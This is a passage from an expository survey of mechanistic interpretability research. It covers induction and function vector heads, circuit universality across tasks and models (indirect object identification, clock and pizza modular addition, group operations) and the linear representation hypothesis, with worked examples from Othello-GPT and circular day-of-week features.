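| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

The examples of abstract matching came from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped with an invented task in which a month and a fruit meant 1, a colour and an animal meant 2, and so on. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These heads show that the same component can both copy and match more abstract patterns, but a few examples can't show how much of in-context learning works this way.

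Olsson and colleagues also named a serious alternative, that the sudden change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers. Induction heads would then appear alongside other mechanisms, which might account for more of a large model's in-context learning than induction heads do.

### Function vector heads

Later experiments favour something close to this alternative. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer, "Cairo", never appears, so a model can't get it by copying. In 2023 two groups found that some attention heads produce a vector that represents the task, here something like "name the capital". Adding this function vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

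To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the saved average. They score the head by how much the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task, asked it to answer an eleventh, and replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. Removing the top function vector heads in this way reduced performance more than removing the top induction heads, especially in larger models.

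Removing induction heads also hurt performance at first, but this was misleading. Although the two groups of heads hardly overlapped, heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of function vector heads while removing induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, this did about as much damage as removing random heads. Performance still fell sharply when they removed function vector heads and kept the top induction heads.

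Much of the conflict with the earlier work arises because the two teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured whether predictions improve later in a text, and Yin and Steinhardt measured whether a model learns a task from examples. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the first measure more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank in larger models. Both teams could therefore be right about what they measured, but using the phrase "in-context learning" for both measures hid the difference.

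Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. They conjectured that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

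Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing most of the reward for copying. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on every token it could have predicted from an earlier matching pair, which was 31.7% of the training text. After training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so the drop was due to which tokens were ignored.

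The altered model still learned tasks from examples at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, but without the sudden change. On 34 tasks whose answers don't come from copying, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from answers that happened to appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those answers from the prompt, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Their main comparison used one training run of each model, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that strong induction heads must form before a model can learn from examples, but it doesn't show that a model could do so with none.

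The evidence about copying itself is much better. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. On one test they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied random sequences better. This is what we would expect if ordinary models form induction heads mainly for copying.

Even copying may need more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports tests on eight small open models. Removing the top induction head clearly hurt copying in three of them but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. The comparison is imperfect because an MLP is far larger than one head, and the tests removed the head by setting its output to zero, which can disrupt a model in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a circuit made only of attention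 heads may not be the complete mechanism.

### What the formulas leave out

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as a bigram table plus "skip-trigrams", patterns such as "keep … in mind" that join an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out in 2023 that this description is not mathematically equivalent to the models, because a head's attention weights must add up to one. More attention to one token therefore means less for the others.

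For example, suppose that a head at "the" gives "guitar" an attention score of 2 and "parliament" a score of 6, and that all other words score too low to matter. Attending fully to "guitar" raises the logit of "strings" by 3, and attending to "parliament" does nothing to it. In a text with only "guitar", the head adds about 3. If both words are present, the weight on "guitar" is

e² / (e² + e⁶) ≈ 0.018

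and the head adds only about 0.05. No sum of skip-trigrams can reproduce this. The entry for "guitar" would have to be 3 and the entry for "parliament" 0, so the two together would still give 3.

This correction does not change the formulas, which already included softmax, and Elhage and colleagues mention the normalisation in an aside. But it does mean that single entries in a head's tables are not enough to determine its behaviour, because how much the entry for "guitar" matters depends on which other words tend to appear in the same text. The weights alone do not contain that information.

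Layer normalisation causes a similar difficulty. Before each layer reads the stream, the model subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Every step except the division is fixed and can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the whole stream, so if some component writes a large vector that favours no particular word, the standard deviation rises and the contributions of all other components shrink. The model becomes less confident, but you could not see this by examining only that component's own path to the logits. Elhage and colleagues add that the rescaling makes it hard to compare paths that go through different layers.

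MLPs are a much bigger gap, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Path expansion does work up to the input of a neuron in the first layer. If w is the row of weights through which that neuron reads the stream, then

inputᵢ = w W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (w Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ

Multiplying the weights gives the effect of each token on a neuron's input, both directly and through each attention head. The effect of a last-layer neuron's output on the logits is also linear. But the neuron applies a nonlinear function between its input and output, so one cannot multiply through it. The alternative is to work out what each neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this except near the start of the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

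The number of paths is a problem even without MLPs. Consider 12 layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, and hold the attention weights fixed. In each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options. The total is

13¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³

Only 144 of these paths go through exactly one head, while about 38% go through a head in every layer. The attention scores need their own expansion. A score in the last layer combines a path to the query with a path to the key, so it has 13¹¹ × 13¹¹ terms, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴.

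Most of the terms may be negligible. Elhage and colleagues found a way to estimate how much the terms contribute without listing them. They ran a model several times with its attention weights frozen, each time letting information pass through one more head in a row, and recorded how much the loss improved. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads added little. But they suspected that such paths matter more in larger models, where a chain of heads could, for instance, find the subject of the previous clause. The formula for a large model is exact, but it has trillions of terms, and researchers can't tell from the formula which few to study.

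### Chemistry and organisms

Tan compared the framework to an animal's chemistry, which is too low a level for answering questions about the animal's goals. The size of the tables the framework produces supports his comparison. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the OV circuit of a single head in a one-layer model has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand such a model the way one understands a giant linear regression, but admit that nobody could hold it all in mind.

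One could reply that a paradigm should supply the right language and that the explanations come later. By this standard the framework has done well. It gave researchers units to look for and specified which units could interact. It also led to experiments with definite predictions, such as the one with mixed keys, and its claims about induction heads were precise enough for others to refute the most ambitious of them. This is much of what Kuhn meant by normal science. The framework can be correct even if it doesn't explain a model's goals.

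The reply addresses whether the framework is a paradigm, but Tan also asked for high explanatory power. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse engineer models well enough to explain safety problems and perhaps anticipate new ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) suggests checking work with this goal by asking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt. When a prompt repeats a phrase, knowing about induction heads adds little to what a reader would already guess. When a model names the capital of Egypt, researchers can identify the heads that carry the task, but the framework does not explain how a vector comes to mean "name the capital".

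Biology needed concepts such as the gene, which researchers used for decades before they knew its chemistry. The feature is the obvious candidate for such a concept in interpretability. Chris Olah, who helped create the transformer circuits framework, revisited it with features in mind in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The same month, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to its maps of how a model processes single prompts.

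The original algebra carries over easily. Suppose the stream at the current token is a sum of feature directions dₐ with strengths fₐ, and the stream at an earlier token is a sum of directions d_b with strengths g_b. The attention score is then

Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (dₐᵀ W_QK d_b)

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features, such as a pronoun at the current token and a woman's name at the earlier one. A researcher can read a short list of such pairs far more easily than a table of 2.5 billion token pairs. But this requires the stream to be a sum of a manageable number of meaningful directions, and the framework does not imply that it is.

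## Do the same circuits recur across tasks and models?

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, and if every model solved every task in its own way, researchers would have to start again each time. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) points out that a separate circuit for every task would be no easier to understand than the full model. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or random starting weights. If this is true, an explanation of one small model partly explains many others.

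Two models can be similar in several ways. They might contain the same kind of part, such as an induction head. They might also connect their parts in the same way, or carry out the same algorithm with different parts.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

The most studied circuit in a language model completes "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Ana". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Ana is the indirect object of "gave". A simple algorithm can solve it by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small does it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

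The team worked backwards from the output, patching what each head passes directly to particular later parts of the model. They found 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Previous-token | Records at "went" that "Tom" came before it |
| Induction | At the second "Tom", attends to "went" and signals where the first "Tom" was |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "Tom", attends to the first and sends a similar signal |
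| S-inhibition | At the final "to", uses these signals to steer the name movers away from "Tom" |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attends to "Ana" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the right name if the name movers are missing |

Each head matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit covers just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, a faithfulness score of 87%.

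The team also used the circuit to predict how to mislead the model. If the model avoids repeated names, mentioning Ana a second time should cause more wrong answers. Adding a sentence about Ana raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, whereas the share was 0.4% with an extra sentence about Tom. The prediction was correct, although the team admitted that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

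Other tests went less well. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The team then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap it found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLPs do, yet the model could not do the task when the team removed every MLP after the first layer.

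Even the 87% depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with reasonable variations. They ablated single connections instead of whole heads, used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

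The percentage also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or about 138%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is defined only relative to a particular ablation method. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that supply it. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information. Two teams using different methods could therefore find different circuits in the same model without either making a mistake, which makes it harder to compare circuits across models.

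### Reuse on a second task

Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, with one difference. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer, but the one active negative head in GPT-2 medium helps by lowering the logit of the repeated name. That head contributes more to the result than any other head.

They then tried a task with no obvious connection to names, in which the prompt lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 out of 32, or 78%, were the same. The heads that copy "Ana" in one task also copy "red" in the other. The main difference is in how other heads steer them. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name, while in the colour task a different group steers them towards the right colour.

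The S-inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and didn't help. The model got only 49.6% of the answers right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed in the way the name circuit predicts. This result is much better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, because the researchers used what they learned from one task to predict the effect of an intervention on another.

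### Addition on a clock

In small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers can write down the whole algorithm and compare it across hundreds of training runs. The standard task is modular addition, which works like a clock: three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. (Grokking is when a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data.)

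The network places each number a on several circles, at the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency and differs from circle to circle. The network then adds angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

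This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 100 + 30, for which the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. With equal weights, the scores of three candidates are:

| Candidate | Frequency 14 only | All five frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

A network with only frequency 14 would give 17 and 9 almost the same score. At the other frequencies, different numbers get almost the same score as 17, so adding the scores across frequencies separates 17 clearly from the rest.

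The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. Few explanations of a neural network fit this well, so researchers could reasonably expect other networks to add the same way.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some don't. They trained networks on addition with 59 numbers and fixed the attention weights in some of them. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoints of all pairs with a given sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to, much like finding a slice of pizza. The logit for each circle is

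|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm has only the second factor. The first factor makes the network less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the right answer scores 0.97 for the first sum and 0.26 for the second. The right answer to 1 + 7 scores 0 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle.

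In one network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have taken 75% as decent support for it.

Zhong and colleagues could switch between the algorithms by changing how much of its normal attention a network kept. More attention favoured the clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Many networks used neither method. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about 34% of those with one layer arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers.

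### Attempts at unification

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 34 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is 17. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number in the range belongs to both sets.

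Since 113 is prime, it has no such divisors, but a frequency can group numbers in nearly the same way. At frequency 14, the numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 lie next to each other on the circle, so a neuron that responds to 17 also responds to these neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each frequency puts 17 in a different set, and the right answer is the only number near the centre of every set.

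Their theory also predicts that a network needs few frequencies, and that this number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. By their bound, with a modulus of 113, 4 random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of its own score. With a modulus a hundred times larger, 8 are enough. In trained networks of several types, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. The exception is the simplest network, with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which uses every frequency.

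This is progress, but the shared description no longer specifies whether a network's confidence depends on the distance between a and b. That dependence lets us predict which sums a pizza network is likely to get wrong.

Networks can also seem to use more different algorithms than they do. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the mathematical tool used in the analysis. Multiplication turns into addition when numbers are written as powers of the same base. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper reordered the numbers by their exponents, it found that the network used only a few frequencies, as in the clock algorithm.

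### Three explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Clock addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that you can combine and undo. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as a single shuffle.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such groups. The network represents each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. It then scores each candidate c by

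trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix and the trace is as large as it can be. For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is Nanda and colleagues' formula again. Even on this account universality was only partial, since a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and which ones a network learned varied between training runs.

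Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. Suppose one shuffle moves a card from place 1 to place 3, and the next moves the card in place 3 to place 5. The combined shuffle moves a card from place 1 to place 5, which only 24 of the 120 shuffles do. With a few such facts, the network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues recount that this result undermined the claim that one matrix algorithm explains every group.

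Both teams had run experiments that seemed to support their explanation. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues described structure in the networks that neither earlier explanation had included, and tested their own explanation with compact proofs. For networks trained on shuffles of five objects, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, about three times faster than by checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is a good reason to prefer the newer explanation, but not a conclusive one, because more than half of the networks still lack such a guarantee.

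### Tests in larger language models

Researchers can't write out the algorithm of a large language model in this way, so they compare which parts matter and what those parts do. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the name circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the smallest model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over these roles, and the algorithm stayed much the same throughout training and across model sizes. However, all Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

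An overlap between two circuits can also mean less than it seems to. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, the name task and exam questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether a task's circuit stays the same from one example to the next, and whether removing it hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. With their main method for finding circuits, the results were:

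| | Circuits of heads and MLP layers | Circuits of single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's common circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits recur, but largely because they share general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. The neuron circuits are specific to their task but change from example to example. A second method for finding circuits showed the same contrast between coarse and neuron circuits. However, the two methods' coarse circuits for the same task overlapped less than the first method's coarse circuits for two different tasks.

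This weakens the 78% overlap as evidence that the name and colour tasks share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so shared MLP layers can't explain the overlap, but some of the shared heads might be useful for almost any task. Their repair of the colour circuit is better evidence, because it depended on what particular heads do.

Some of the variation between circuits may come from the search used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits for five kinds of input. In three Pythia models, connections found for only one kind of input rarely turned up again when the search was repeated, but most of the connections found for all five kinds did. In each of five models, these shared connections alone gave the right token 72% to 107% of the probability that the full circuit gave it. This is good evidence that a model has a stable core of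 connections, though it doesn't show that different models have the same core.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) argues against treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. It compared how much circuitry different programming languages share within models trained on code. The ranking was similar across models, but the amount of sharing differed.

The evidence for recurrence is strongest for kinds of parts. Induction heads and heads that copy a name appear in many models, although the same kind of head can help in one model and interfere in another. Whole algorithms recur in some cases, such as the name task in related models, but models solve even a task as simple as clock addition in several ways. Individual heads and neurons are the least stable. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays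 the same across models, and note that in some settings even the high-level mechanisms vary. However, a more general description usually predicts less about any one model. "Copy the name that occurs only once" applies to every model that does the task well, but we can't use it to predict what will happen when someone removes the heads that copy the name.

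## Do models represent concepts as straight directions?

A circuit diagram shows which parts of a model pass information to one another, but not what form the information takes on the way. When a head writes to the residual stream, later parts have to pick out its contribution from everything else in the stream. Most researchers assume that this works because each piece of information has its own direction, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the idea popular. They call a representation linear if

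activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the fixed direction of one feature and each x is a number for how strongly the feature is present.

Take an invented stream with only two entries. The direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "past tense" is (0.8, −0.6). A French text with strength 2 for French and 1 for past tense has the activation

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1)

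Multiplying the activation by the French direction gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is the strength of French, even though neither entry represents French by itself. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) would remove French and leave the tense unchanged. If models work like this, a researcher can read a concept with one multiplication and change it with one addition.

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors roughly obey sums like "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that such results depended heavily on the test. With one set of word vectors, accuracy was 75% on an early analogy benchmark and under 30% on a larger one. The survey counts 5 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, though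 they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### Some features or all of them

Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak claim that models represent some of the features they use as directions from the strong claim that they represent all of them this way. A few good examples are enough to establish the weak claim, but adding more can't establish the strong one.

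Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also doubts that a model must explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess program might look up the rule for how knights move and then apply it, or it might have many small mechanisms that together produce only legal knight moves, with no activation that represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the second kind of knowledge tacit. He argued that some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up every rule would also need rules for using what it looked up. If this is right, a complete list of a model's directions could still leave out much of what the model can do. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title would have been better if it had said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong.

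The weak version of the hypothesis is true but implies very little, and the strong version goes further than most methods require. A more useful hypothesis for interpretability researchers would be that directions account for most of what matters to a model's behaviour, but this is much harder to test than either version.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three ideas behind the word "linear":

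- **Subspace:** the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Researchers call this steering.

They proved that the three are connected in the last layer of a language model. The model scores each word by multiplying the final vector, λ, by a vector γ that belongs to the word. Since softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probability,

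log (P("queen") / P("king")) = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences for all such pairs point in one direction, that direction is automatically a probe for gender in every context.

Steering is harder, because the added vector must raise the score for "female" without affecting, say, the choice between French and English. Training does not determine the angles between directions, so we cannot count on the convenient case where the directions for independent concepts are at right angles. For example, the word directions for language and gender might be (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every word vector and halve the first entry of every final vector, every score stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart.

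Park and colleagues therefore measure angles differently. Their causal inner product is any measure under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are at right angles. Under an assumption about how concepts vary across the vocabulary, one such measure is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. With this measure, one can turn the direction that reads a concept into the vector that steers it.

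The researchers tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The researchers could also steer the model's output by adding a concept's vector. After "Long live the", the model's most likely word was "king". As they added more of the vector for "female", the most likely word became "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

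The evidence from right angles is weaker. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. LLaMA-2 7B uses vectors with 4,096 entries, and the cosine between two random directions of that size is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so we would expect concepts to be nearly at right angles by default. This objection doesn't affect the evidence from the alignment of word pairs, because Park and colleagues compared those with random pairs.

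More importantly, the proof applies only to the last layer, because it depends on the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, but it has the same limit. But most experiments find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues point out. Nobody has explained why, and the proof does not justify using a probe in those layers.

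### Reading a board from a list of moves

One of the best tests of the hypothesis in a network's middle layers uses Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the discs they enclose. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from a list of earlier moves, with no description of the board. A nonlinear probe could recover the state of each square from the activations but a linear probe could not, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis.

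In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. The ranges below cover the layers they tested.

| Method | What it tries to tell apart | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the most common state | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
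| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 88.6–98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

The two linear probes can differ so much because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. Even if the model stores m and t along separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives their product, which is the XOR problem again. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it can recover colours that the model may never represent explicitly.

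Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They added a vector to the model's activations to flip one disc from "yours" to "mine" and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. The earlier nonlinear editing method was more complicated and no more accurate, with 0.12 errors.

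The model's internal board explains only part of what the model does. In the second half of the game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because the model can use simpler rules when few squares are empty. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the model's moves, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

Othello-GPT is good evidence for the hypothesis because the directions passed an intervention test, and because believing in linear representations gave researchers a reason to keep looking after the first probe failed. Tan drew a less favourable lesson, that nobody could tell in advance which features would be linear. If the second probe had also failed, researchers could have suggested a third feature.

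### Uneven steering and rare facts

Results in language models are more mixed. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. But in 2024 Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on a large set of behaviours and found that many did not steer well. A vector could also seem effective on average while its effect varied widely between inputs. For example, effects of +5, +4, −2 and −3 on four inputs average +1, even though the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on two of them.

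They also found that a vector often captured something irrelevant. Suppose a researcher makes a vector for "agreeable" from multiple-choice questions, and the agreeable answer is usually option A. The vector may then make the model choose A whatever the options are.

In a comment on Smith's essay, one of the study's researchers wrote that these failures made it somewhat less likely that models represent the concepts linearly, but that this was far from a rigorous conclusion. The caution seems right, because the test questions may have been poor, the vector may have come from the wrong layer, or "agreeable" may be a useful category for people but not for the model.

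Jack Merullo and others offered a partial explanation in 2025 of when linear structure appears. They studied facts such as "the capital of Egypt is Cairo". For each relation, they looked for a single matrix W and vector b that would convert the activation at the subject into the final vector for the answer:

final vector for the answer = W × (activation at the subject) + b

A linear map works well for countries and their capitals but badly for companies and their chief executives. According to Lee and colleagues, linear maps tend to exist only for pairs of names that often occur together in the training data. Earlier work had found that models can know both kinds of fact well, so the lack of a linear map doesn't mean that the knowledge is missing.

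This result is more useful than another example for or against linear representation because it lets us use the training data alone to predict where linear structure will appear. The evidence so far is correlational, but researchers could test for causation by training two models on texts that differ only in how often certain names occur together.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a straight line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need two or more dimensions. They excluded features that split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into items from a learned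 dictionary. In both models, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another.

A circle is a convenient shape for this kind of arithmetic. With Monday at 0 degrees, each day takes up 360 / 7, or about 51.4 degrees:

| Day | Angle |
| --- | --- |
| Monday | 0° |
| Tuesday | 51.4° |
| Wednesday | 102.9° |
| Thursday | 154.3° |
| Friday | 205.7° |
| Saturday | 257.1° |
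| Sunday | 308.6° |

On a circle, each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees after the one before, so moving forward four days adds about 205.7 degrees. Wednesday is at 102.9 degrees, so four days later is 308.6 degrees, which is Sunday. Starting from Saturday gives 462.9 degrees, which is the same as 102.9 degrees, or Wednesday, because a full turn is 360 degrees. If the days lay on a straight line and were numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, Saturday plus four would be 9, which is past Sunday and matches no day.

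A model needs two directions to store the circle. A day's position along the horizontal axis is the cosine of its angle, which is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the model also needs the vertical axis to tell them apart.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and counted the right answers:

| Model | Days | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
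| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

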